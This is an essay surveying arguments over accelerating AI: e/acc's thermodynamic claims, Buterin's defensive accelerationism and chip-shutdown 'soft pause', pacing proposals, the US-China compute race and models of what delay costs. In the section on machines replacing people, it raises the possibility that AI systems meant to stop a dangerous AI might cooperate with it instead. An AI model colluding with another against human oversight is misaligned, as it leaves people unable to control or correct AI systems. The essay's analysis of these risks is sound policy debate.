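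Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an attack on both e/acc and effective altruism, calls England's theory, the first step in Verdon's argument, highly speculative and criticizes Verdon for writing as if it were settled.

Step two is doubtful even if England is right. Living things do dissipate energy, but natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and sometimes that means using very little energy. Sloths survive by moving slowly, and some bacteria survive for years as almost completely inactive spores. Waste heat is also a poor measure of anything that e/acc values. The Moon absorbs almost nine-tenths of the sunlight that hits it and the Earth only about seven-tenths, so the lifeless Moon turns a larger share of its sunlight into heat.

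Truthdig points out that step three is Verdon's own addition, and that England never extends his theory to economics. England's equations describe particles exchanging heat with their surroundings. To apply them to a stock market, someone would have to define the particles, the force that drives them and the states that count as arrangements, and then show that the mathematics still holds. Without that work, the claim that markets are dissipative structures is an analogy.

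Economic growth has usually meant using more energy, which gives the analogy some appeal. But companies pay for energy, so they try to get more work from each unit rather than burn as much as they can. Chip designers have done this for decades. Total energy use can still rise, because people buy more computing when it gets cheaper. It can also fall. Britain uses much less energy than it did in 2005 and has a larger economy, though part of the fall comes from importing goods it once made. And a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so more intelligence doesn't always require more power.

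The last step, from what tends to happen to what we ought to do, fails even if all the others hold. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about how things are don't imply a conclusion about how they ought to be without a premise about values. Here the missing premise is that people should assist the universe's tendencies. Hardly anyone believes that, since we use medicine to resist the body's tendency to decay.

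It is also odd to promote an outcome that is supposed to follow from a law of nature. If thermodynamics guarantees a vast technological civilisation, safety advocates can't prevent it and there is no reason to be angry with them. But if safety advocates can prevent it, the laws of physics are compatible with both futures and give no reason to prefer either.

A defender of e/acc might instead argue on prudential grounds that societies that grow will outcompete those that don't, so anyone who wants their values to survive should favor growth. This argument is more sensible and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. But it is a prediction about which societies will survive, and a society can also destroy itself by being reckless with a dangerous technology.

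Or the defender might say that dissipation was never the goal. The founders write about converting energy into "utility" on ever grander scales, which would explain why they don't recommend setting fire to oil wells to dissipate energy. I think most supporters believe this. But "utility" means what is worth having, and physics can't be used to determine that. With utility as the goal, e/acc rests on the ordinary techno-optimist claim that growth makes people better off, and the thermodynamics adds no support.

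### If machines replace people

If machines took over the economy, used a thousand times more energy than people ever had, and let humanity die out, that would be a success by the standard of energy use. Verdon acknowledges this implication. According to Truthdig, he and a colleague have written that they feel no special loyalty to biology as the basis for minds or living things. He says he wants to minimise the risk to life as a whole, which he thinks may one day be entirely technological.

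His main answer is that the probability of AI causing such a catastrophe is "zero or near zero". Accelerationists generally expect that if one AI did turn dangerous, many good ones would stop it. This forecast doesn't change the theory's values, so someone who cared about human survival would still want to know what e/acc implies we should do if the forecast is wrong. The answer also depends on the good AIs being strong enough to stop the dangerous one, and on their not finding it easier to cooperate with it than to fight it.

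Verdon also says that e/acc is about spreading "the light of consciousness to the stars". Many people share this value, but it doesn't follow from the movement's thermodynamic theory, because a data centre gives off the same heat whether or not anything inside it is conscious.

His opponents aren't all attached to biology either. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who think that most of what matters morally lies in the far future because most people who could ever live would live then. Truthdig quotes Toby Ord, a prominent longtermist, as writing that keeping humanity as it is forever "may also squander our legacy". Another, Nick Bostrom, would count replacement by machines as an existential catastrophe if the machines lacked consciousness. So the two movements are closer than their insults suggest, which is little comfort to someone who wants their grandchildren to be alive and human.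 They disagree mostly about how likely things are to go wrong.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind more capable than ours, and he took the risk of extinction seriously. He proposed d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

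Some technologies make it easier to attack people, and others make it easier to protect them. Buterin argues that people can live freely without a strong ruler to keep them safe where defence is easy. One of his examples is Switzerland, where mountains made conquest hard and the cantons could govern themselves. If attack is easy, he argues, people either get hurt or hand power to whoever promises protection. He would therefore speed up protective technologies, rather than speed up everything or appoint an authority to decide who may build what.

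He sorts defence into four kinds:

| Kind of defence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Against large physical threats | Local power and food supplies, satellite internet that works in a war |
| Against disease | Air filters, ultraviolet light that kills germs indoors, early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines |
| Against computer attacks | Encryption, software that mathematicians can prove correct, ways to prove a fact about yourself without revealing anything else |
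| Against deception | Prediction markets, and Community Notes on X, which appear only if people who usually disagree both rate them as helpful |

The disease examples are the most convincing. Filtering indoor air protects people from both natural and engineered viruses, and it's hard to see how anyone could use an air filter as a weapon. Filters also solve part of the problem with Andreessen's faith in defence, because they work before anyone has identified the virus or made a vaccine.

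AI itself is much harder to classify as defensive or offensive. A model that finds holes in software will help whoever runs it, and the software's owner needs to patch every hole while an attacker needs only one. In a passage that Willison posted in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the best argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". If the most powerful model counts as defensive, d/acc would permit almost anything that e/acc does. The distinction is useful only to someone willing to say that a particular model, at a particular time, helps attackers more than defenders.

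Another difficulty is speed, since refitting a country's buildings with better ventilation takes years and a new AI model can be released in months. Buterin recognised this in his January 2025 follow-up, "d/acc: one year later", where he considered the possibility that superintelligence might be only a few years away and asked what to do if defences weren't ready.

He would begin with liability, so that those who use AI, and possibly those who build or deploy it, have to pay for the harm it does. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He calls this a "soft pause". One way to do it would be to fit every industrial AI chip with a small component that stops the chip unless three international bodies give fresh approval each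 week. The approvals would be the same for every chip, so the bodies couldn't shut down a rival's chips without shutting down all the others.

This is a clever answer to the fear that safety powers will end up serving whoever holds them, but it has obvious gaps. Chips without the component would keep running, and a state might make its own chips. It is also strange for an advocate of decentralisation to want three bodies that can stop most of the world's AI. Buterin would reply that he wants the switch only as a fallback, and that it gives nobody the power to choose winners.

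Buterin's position is far from e/acc, although he uses the word "accelerationism". He is prepared to switch off nearly all large-scale AI computing for longer than the six-month pause in the 2023 letter. He has described d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc, and also as a new name for differential technological development, an idea that effective altruists already held. The second description seems more accurate to me.

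### Rao's case for pacing

The writer Venkatesh Rao has argued that accelerationists should want to slow down because doing so would serve their goal of speed, whereas Buterin would slow down for safety. Rao first published the essay making this argument in his newsletter on 13 September 2026, during that autumn's debate over pacing, and the technology publisher O'Reilly reprinted it nine days later. Rao is not an opponent of AI. Earlier that month, he had announced that he would use it at every stage of the newsletter, including the writing.

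Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) states its thesis in its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This adapts a soldiers' saying, "slow is smooth and smooth is fast", which means that people who hurry make mistakes and lose more time fixing them than they saved.

Whether it's true of AI depends on how much time the industry would lose by hurrying. Nuclear power is the usual cautionary example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors, although rising costs had already put many of those plans in trouble. A serious AI accident might set AI back in a similar way.

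As a hypothetical example, suppose developers could spend ten years at full speed or at 80% of it. The slower path would yield eight years' worth of full-speed progress. If it prevented every shutdown caused by an accident, it would come out ahead whenever the faster path lost more than two years to such shutdowns. If it prevented only half of the lost time, the faster path would have to lose more than about three years and four months. So the thesis could easily be right or wrong, and nobody has good estimates of how much time would be lost to shutdowns or how much of that loss pacing would prevent.

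*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines pacing as choosing the speed of AI development, so that a country goes faster when its defences are strong and slower when they aren't. This definition suits accelerationists better than one that only allows slowing down. But Leicht also says that nobody knows yet how to put pacing into practice, and a clumsy version could lose more time than it saved.

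Fist and Khan, researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reach a conclusion close to Rao's by a different argument. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they think that with the right preparation, AI capabilities might advance faster than they do today while society manages the risks of AI that automates its own development. They want the United States to prepare now for a future in which some form of pacing is necessary, which is a weaker commitment than wanting the country to slow down.

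I would still call Rao's thesis accelerationism, because it recommends pacing as a way to get more AI progress overall. It differs from e/acc, which opposes nearly anything that would slow AI down, but safety advocates can rely on its supporters only up to a point. If someone showed that pacing would delay advanced AI by ten years and make it much safer, a safety advocate would probably still favour pacing, but a person who had favoured it only because it was faster would have to oppose it.

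## The argument that the United States must out-build China in compute

Rao values speed because it brings the benefits of AI sooner. Many American officials and executives value it mainly because China is building AI too. Their argument has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain lasting economic and military power.
2. Compute decides which country leads.
3. China is close enough to overtake the United States.
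4. Safety rules, slow permits or a pause would cost the United States its lead.

People usually conclude both that the United States should build chips, data centres and power stations as fast as it can and that safety rules shouldn't get in the way. The first three premises are enough to support the first conclusion, and they can also support keeping chips from China. They give a reason to weaken a safety rule only if the rule would slow American developers enough to lose the lead.

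| Policy | What someone must believe to support it because of China |
|---|---|
| Build more data centres and power stations | Leadership brings lasting power, compute decides who leads, and China is close |
| Deny China advanced chips | All of that, and China can't soon make enough chips of its own |
| Sell China advanced chips | Leadership brings lasting power, and it depends on how many people rely on American technology |
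| Shorten permit procedures | The case for building holds, and permits are what delays construction |
| Weaken or block safety rules | The case for building holds, and the rules would slow developers enough to lose the lead |
| Refuse to pause alone | China could overtake during the pause, and its lead would be worse than the dangers the pause reduces |

Andreessen gave an early version of the argument at the end of his June 2023 essay. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He argued that China saw AI as a tool for controlling its population and intended to spread that model across the world. He proposed following Ronald Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose", but didn't discuss how many chips or power stations winning would take.

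A month later, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that once China comes up in conversations in Washington, people suddenly agree that American technology companies need to succeed.

### What the leader would gain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* (2025) points out that people who favour racing rarely use the term. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", which is a weaker claim, since a country can be sure of winning its wars without being able to rule the world.

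In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage of a lead in superintelligence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose weapons he estimates were 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give a military advantage as large as the coalition's.

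But China, unlike Iraq, has hundreds of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even those, by finding submarines, sending tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and building thousands of interceptors for every missile. Amodei is less certain in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks powerful AI might locate submarines or manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. He admits that such things may turn out to be impossible, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

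Specialists disagree about this too. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. The papers discuss, among other questions, whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mostly make destructive power available to more people. If it mostly makes such power more widely available, being ahead of China offers less protection, because the attacker might be a small group elsewhere.

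A decisive advantage would also be dangerous to acquire. Aschenbrenner notes that a country about to fall permanently behind would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's data centres while it still could. So the more decisive the advantage, the greater the chance that the race starts a war, and anyone who argues for racing because the advantage is decisive has to weigh that risk.

The word "lasting" in the first premise needs its own defence. AI companies have often caught up with each other within months. If Chinese developers can catch up with American ones, Americans could presumably do the same, and falling behind would be a temporary setback. Amodei's answer is that each generation of AI will help design the next, so at some point the leader may pull away faster than anyone can follow, which he calls a "runaway advantage". This makes the argument consistent, because catching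 up could be easy now and nearly impossible later, but the urgency then depends on a forecast of how far AI will automate its own development.

A milder version of the premise doesn't need that forecast. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, objects to the word "race" because there may be no finish line. It describes a long contest over who has the best models, uses them most at home, sells them abroad, and stays politically stable as the economy changes. China could have slightly worse models and still gain the overall advantage by adopting them faster. This version is more believable than a forecast of world domination, but it also makes a few months' delay in training new models matter less.

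### What a lead is supposed to be for

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains the best-known plan for using a lead in AI, the "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would gain the lead by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly and keeping chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would then combine military superiority (the stick) with an offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it (the carrot). Eventually its worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would give up competing and take the same offer. Amodei hopes this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies remain dominant permanently.

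Aschenbrenner has a similar ending in mind. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

Both plans leave a problem unsolved. If the United States were strong enough to dictate the deal, it would also be strong enough to break it, so China's leaders would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce. If they expected the United States to break that promise, they would do better to race harder, steal what they could or attack early. The plans work best if China believes it has already lost and isn't very frightened of the United States.

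In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy a "suicide race" because he expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, in which case it wouldn't matter which country built it. He argues that an American push would make a Chinese push almost certain, and that both sides would cut corners. He would let companies build as much "tool AI" (AI that people can control) as they like, but keep AGI off the market until its makers could give numerical safety guarantees, as jet engine makers must.

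Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards for selfish reasons, as they did with drugs and aircraft. That is plausible if both governments share his view of the danger, but a government that thought it could control AGI would see no selfish reason to wait. Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree with Tegmark mainly because they think control is achievable.

### Why compute, and why China might catch up

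Anthropic gives two main reasons for ranking compute above talent and data. For more than a decade, developers have improved models largely by training them with more compute. They also need compute to find better algorithms, because they must test each idea with experiments. An advantage in chips should therefore lead to an advantage in algorithms, and this effect should grow as AI systems do more of the research.

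Aschenbrenner gives compute a smaller share of the credit. He thinks better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress. A rough way to combine the two is to multiply them:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer whose algorithms are ten times as efficient can match a rival who has ten times as many chips. Aschenbrenner expects America's lead in algorithms to be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in cluster size within a few years. But he also thinks the main ideas could be explained in an hour's phone call, and that Chinese spies could easily get them from laboratories as poorly guarded as those of 2024. Stealing a finished model's weights would be even worse, since the thief wouldn't have to train anything. His reasoning implies that guarding the laboratories may do as much for the American lead as an enormous construction programme.

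How a country divides its compute also matters. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that just putting American compute under one organisation would probably bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. A country with fewer chips might partly compensate by concentrating them in one project, which is easier for a government that can give companies orders.

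Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China's way to compete would be to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He thought China's chips were good enough, though they were made with an older manufacturing process. Huawei's Ascend 910B offered perhaps a half to a third as much performance for the money as an equivalent Nvidia chip. But he estimated that making the processor itself accounts for less than 5% of what an Nvidia customer pays, so China could spend several times as much on manufacturing without making the whole data centre several times more expensive. China also builds power stations quickly. In the previous decade, it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

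*High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, a letter published by deeplearning.ai, argues that the United States is still ahead but that China has the momentum to overtake it, as a fast-growing start-up can overtake a giant. That momentum could come from China's lively open-weight developers and its push into chip-making. This is a reason for concern, but the momentum may not last, since many fast-growing start-ups stop growing.

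Anthropic also thinks China is close, but it believes Chinese developers lack the chips to keep up by honest means. It says they stay close by smuggling chips, renting them in data centres abroad, and distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones to copy much of their ability. If Anthropic is right, Washington can protect the lead by closing those routes, but that won't be enough if Aschenbrenner is right about China's ability to build. A later section covers measurements of chips and power that can help to decide between them.

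### Aschenbrenner's hundred-gigawatt cluster

*IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, has the most detailed version of the building programme. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to train one model. Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and assumes that the largest cluster will keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or a little more than threefold, making it 10,000 times larger after eight years. He counts chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he was writing, and assumes each needs about a kilowatt of power.

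| Year | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

A 100-gigawatt cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of the electricity the United States generates. Aschenbrenner calls these back-of-the-envelope figures. He also thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI, so the trillion-dollar cluster is for what comes after AGI, or in case AGI is harder than he expects.

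He thinks power will be harder to find than chips or money, and he would get it from natural gas. About 1,200 new wells could supply the largest cluster, and 40 rigs could drill them in under a year. The power plants would cost around $100 billion. In his view, the obstacles are "entirely self-made": environmental reviews, utility regulation, slow approval of transmission lines, and climate promises by the government and technology companies.

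In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with seeing early that power would be the bottleneck, but also reports that the wait for the largest gas turbines has reached six years. Aschenbrenner said that turbines would be harder to get than gas, yet he expected a plant to take about two years. This delay comes from the turbine factories rather than from permits, so even a government that abolished every environmental review would have to wait for turbines or find another source of power.

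Aschenbrenner is more concerned about where data centres are built than about where chips are made. Some Middle Eastern governments have offered cheap power and quick approval for data centres, but he fears that they could seize them or let China steal the model weights. He is happy to leave chip factories to Japan and South Korea. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium mines abroad, and putting data centres abroad to building and storing nuclear bombs there.

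### The step from building to weaker safety rules

The fourth premise combines separate claims about permits, safety rules and pauses, and people often use evidence for one to support the others. Aschenbrenner makes a good case that permits can delay a power line by years, but this isn't evidence that a law requiring safety tests would delay a model by years. A developer that has to wait a month for an outside test before releasing a model loses a month of sales, but it can spend that month training the next one. A pause on training would also stop that work.

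OpenAI made the broader claim in its March 2025 response to the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI plan. The cover letter by Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, opens by quoting Trump's order that the United States should "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. Meyer's *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (2025) reports that the company used competition with China to argue against copyright limits and state AI bills. Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a combination of looser regulation at home and tighter restrictions on China.

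The copyright argument at least has a clear mechanism. Developers train models on text and images, and if Chinese companies can use all of it while American companies can't, the Americans have less to train on. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reports the related point that an authoritarian government is unusually well placed to gather data and expand its energy supply. But a rule about copyright has very little to do with a rule about testing for biological weapons. To show that the state bills would make the country lose its lead, OpenAI would have to examine what each bill requires and how long compliance takes.

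OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same office again in October and tied the American lead to "chips, data, talent and energy". It also praised the Department of Energy for moving to simplify the state-by-state procedures that delay new energy infrastructure. An AI safety advocate could support simplifying those procedures without giving up any of their own positions.

The Paris AI summit of February 2025 showed that people who want the United States to lead China in AI can disagree about whether attention to safety would lose the race. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to discuss opportunity rather than safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In a statement on the summit, Anthropic also called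 for democracies to lead in AI and to govern the supply chain for chips, but it described AI as bringing "serious risks to be managed".

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, combined measures to speed up AI development with security measures. It called for exempting many data centres from lengthy environmental review, opening federal land to them and expanding the electricity grid. It also called for federal agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules. On security, it called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and enforce chip export controls more strictly. The administration was committed to winning the race and thought that some testing was compatible with doing so.

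In the same essay where he urges democracies to outmatch China, Amodei repeats his call for disclosure laws and asks for strict limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, including a ban on using it for mass surveillance of their own citizens. He compares AI in the hands of democracies to an immune system, which people need to survive but which sometimes attacks the body. A later section examines the evidence on whether such rules would slow a country down.

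### Selling chips to China or denying them

People who accept that the United States must lead disagree about whether to sell chips to China. In 2025 the chip designer Nvidia and Trump's adviser David Sacks argued for selling them within limits. Amodei argues against selling any advanced chips.

The argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China rests on software. Programmers write AI code for these chips with tools called CUDA, and rewriting that code for another company's chips is slow and expensive. As long as Chinese programmers use Nvidia, they improve a system that an American company controls. If Washington cuts them off, they have to make Huawei's chips work. Huawei then gets the customers, money and practice it needs to improve, and can eventually offer a complete Chinese system to the rest of the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese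 developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the whole set of chips, software and models.

Selling chips to China also preserves leverage that a complete ban would use up immediately, since Washington can threaten to cut off the supply only while sales continue. Nvidia can spend its Chinese revenue on designing better chips, and Washington can hold back the newest ones so that China stays a generation behind. Trump adopted a version of this policy in December 2025, when he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers.

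Amodei's case for denying China chips depends on timing. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the decisive period for AI will probably fall within those years. A chip sold now would therefore help China during that period, while the benefit of China's promised dependence on American technology would come later, perhaps too late. He compares the sales to giving North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison is unfair to the other side, since a bomb has one use and most chips will run ordinary businesses, but his argument about timing doesn't depend on it.

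Anthropic adds two objections to the hope that selling chips to China will keep it dependent on American technology. Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the export controls began, so renewed sales of Nvidia's chips are unlikely to make it stop. China could also use imported American chips at home while exporting Huawei's to poorer countries. In that case, American sales would help Huawei expand abroad, the outcome the sellers most want to prevent.

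The sellers have a reasonable reply. If China will soon make enough chips whatever Washington does, denying it American chips gains little time and gives up a large market permanently. It may also give Beijing slightly less reason to avoid a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, because China would lose less if the factories there stopped. And it depends on enforcement that smugglers have already evaded.

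As in the dispute over regulation, nearly everyone here has money at stake, so motives are a poor guide to who is right. Nvidia wants customers, Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Aschenbrenner's AI investment fund manages over $1.5 billion, according to an Aalborg University course guide.

The two sides disagree most about how soon AI will become overwhelmingly powerful. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had turned out wrong. If AI spreads over decades like earlier technologies, market share and software habits matter a great deal, and those who favor selling chips to China have the better case. But selling a rival the chips it most lacks makes little sense if a few years will settle who holds a runaway advantage.

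Some people oppose a month of safety testing because the race with China is so close, but also favour selling China powerful chips. This popular combination of views is hard to defend because it treats the American lead as fragile in one case and secure in the other. They could say that by leadership they mean market share, which the tests would hurt and the sales would help. But then they can't also appeal to the danger of Chinese military domination within a few years, which was why a month's delay seemed to matter so much.

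One possible compromise is to rent chips to Chinese customers instead of selling them. An American company could run the chips in data centres outside China and cut off a customer's access at any time, whereas it could not take back a chip it had sold. Anthropic regards such access as a loophole, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Its worry is justified in one respect, because a customer who has trained a model on rented chips can copy the weights back to China.

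## Calculations of what delay costs

People who worry about China object that delaying AI would give up a lead, while Andreessen objects that it would let people die, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Whether delay would cause more deaths than it prevents depends on a few quantities, so it can be calculated.

About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion, or 0.7%. Suppose AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, but might instead kill everyone. A year's delay then costs up to 60 million lives. It also saves 8.2 billion lives multiplied by however much it lowers the chance of extinction. The two sides balance when

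8.2 billion × reduction in risk = 60 million

so the delay breaks even, for people now alive, if it lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would be worth a year, and cutting it from 10% to 9.8% would not. When the risk is high the threshold is a little lower, because some of the 60 million would have died anyway when the AI went wrong.

The threshold is in percentage points, which is why people who disagree about the total risk disagree about delay. Belrose and Pope put the risk at about 1%, so to favor a one-year delay they would have to believe it removes nearly three-quarters of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50% needs to believe only that a year's delay lowers it to about 49.6%.

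An AI that prevented only a tenth of deaths would save 6 million people a year, and the threshold would fall to 0.07 percentage points. Even that is too favorable to the case for speed, because most of those people would later die of something else, many of them soon.

If a year's delay in AI pushes the whole process of testing and distributing new drugs back by a year, the world eventually loses a full year of their benefit. This weakens a common reply to Andreessen, that a year's delay matters little because new drugs need years of trials and more years to reach poor countries anyway. A better reply is that a pause on frontier models wouldn't push the whole process back, because medical researchers could go on using the AI they already have.

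### Bostrom's two answers

The threshold falls again if the calculation includes future generations. Suppose 82 billion people would be born if humanity survived, ten for every person now alive. Extinction would then eliminate about 90 billion present and future lives. A year's delay would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points for an AI that ended all deaths, or 0.007 points for one that prevented a tenth of them.

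Nick Bostrom extended this reasoning to the spread of civilisation across nearby galaxies in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". Like an accelerationist, he began with the losses from delay. Such a civilisation could support so many people that, he estimated, every second of delay in getting there forgoes at least 100 trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a year's delay loses less than a billionth of that future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

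There are two good reasons to doubt that the threshold falls so close to zero. Harris's *Summary* (2023) describes one from the philosopher David Thorstad, who challenges the idea that small reductions in risk have astronomical value. If every century carries a 20% chance of extinction, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, and surviving one danger mostly leaves it exposed to the next. The vast future adds much to the value of reducing risk now only if the danger eventually passes.

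The other reason is that waiting is also dangerous. A nuclear war or an engineered virus could end humanity during the delay, and a well-behaved superintelligence might have prevented it. In the model in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), the time to launch is when further safety work would lower the risk from AI no faster than other risks accumulate. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

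More than twenty years after "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked what would be best for people already alive, leaving future generations out. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once therefore raises life expectancy if

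(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, and hardly anyone who wants a pause means never. So Bostrom also works out how long to wait when safety research keeps lowering the risk. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. Some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

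| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly fall is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of safety progress, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary when it is very fast.

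The waits in the table are short largely because Bostrom simplifies by converting an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Only about 0.7% of people die in a given year, because most of the world is young and will die much later, and this lower figure is the relevant one for a short delay. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, using 0.7% in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to almost 12 years, or to roughly ten after allowing for people now alive dying faster as they age. So even someone who cares only about existing people might want a fairly long delay.

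In his fuller models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, and later yields diminishing returns. A pause just before deployment is therefore much more valuable than one years earlier, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable would, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

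He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, so that AI leaps forward when it ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, describes the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits the first half of the slogan better than the second. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

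### How much risk is worth taking to get rich

Most of what people expect from AI is wealth rather than longer life, and counting deaths can't put a value on wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, weighs the two against each other. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, describes a person's wellbeing in a year with a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

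Here c is consumption, and ū is a constant set so that being alive is worth more than being dead, which is valued at zero. The important number is γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing can never rise above ū.

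In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000.

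If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, which would increase consumption 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start for either value of γ, because the ratio is then five and the value of life is already six.

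Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start, and he calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

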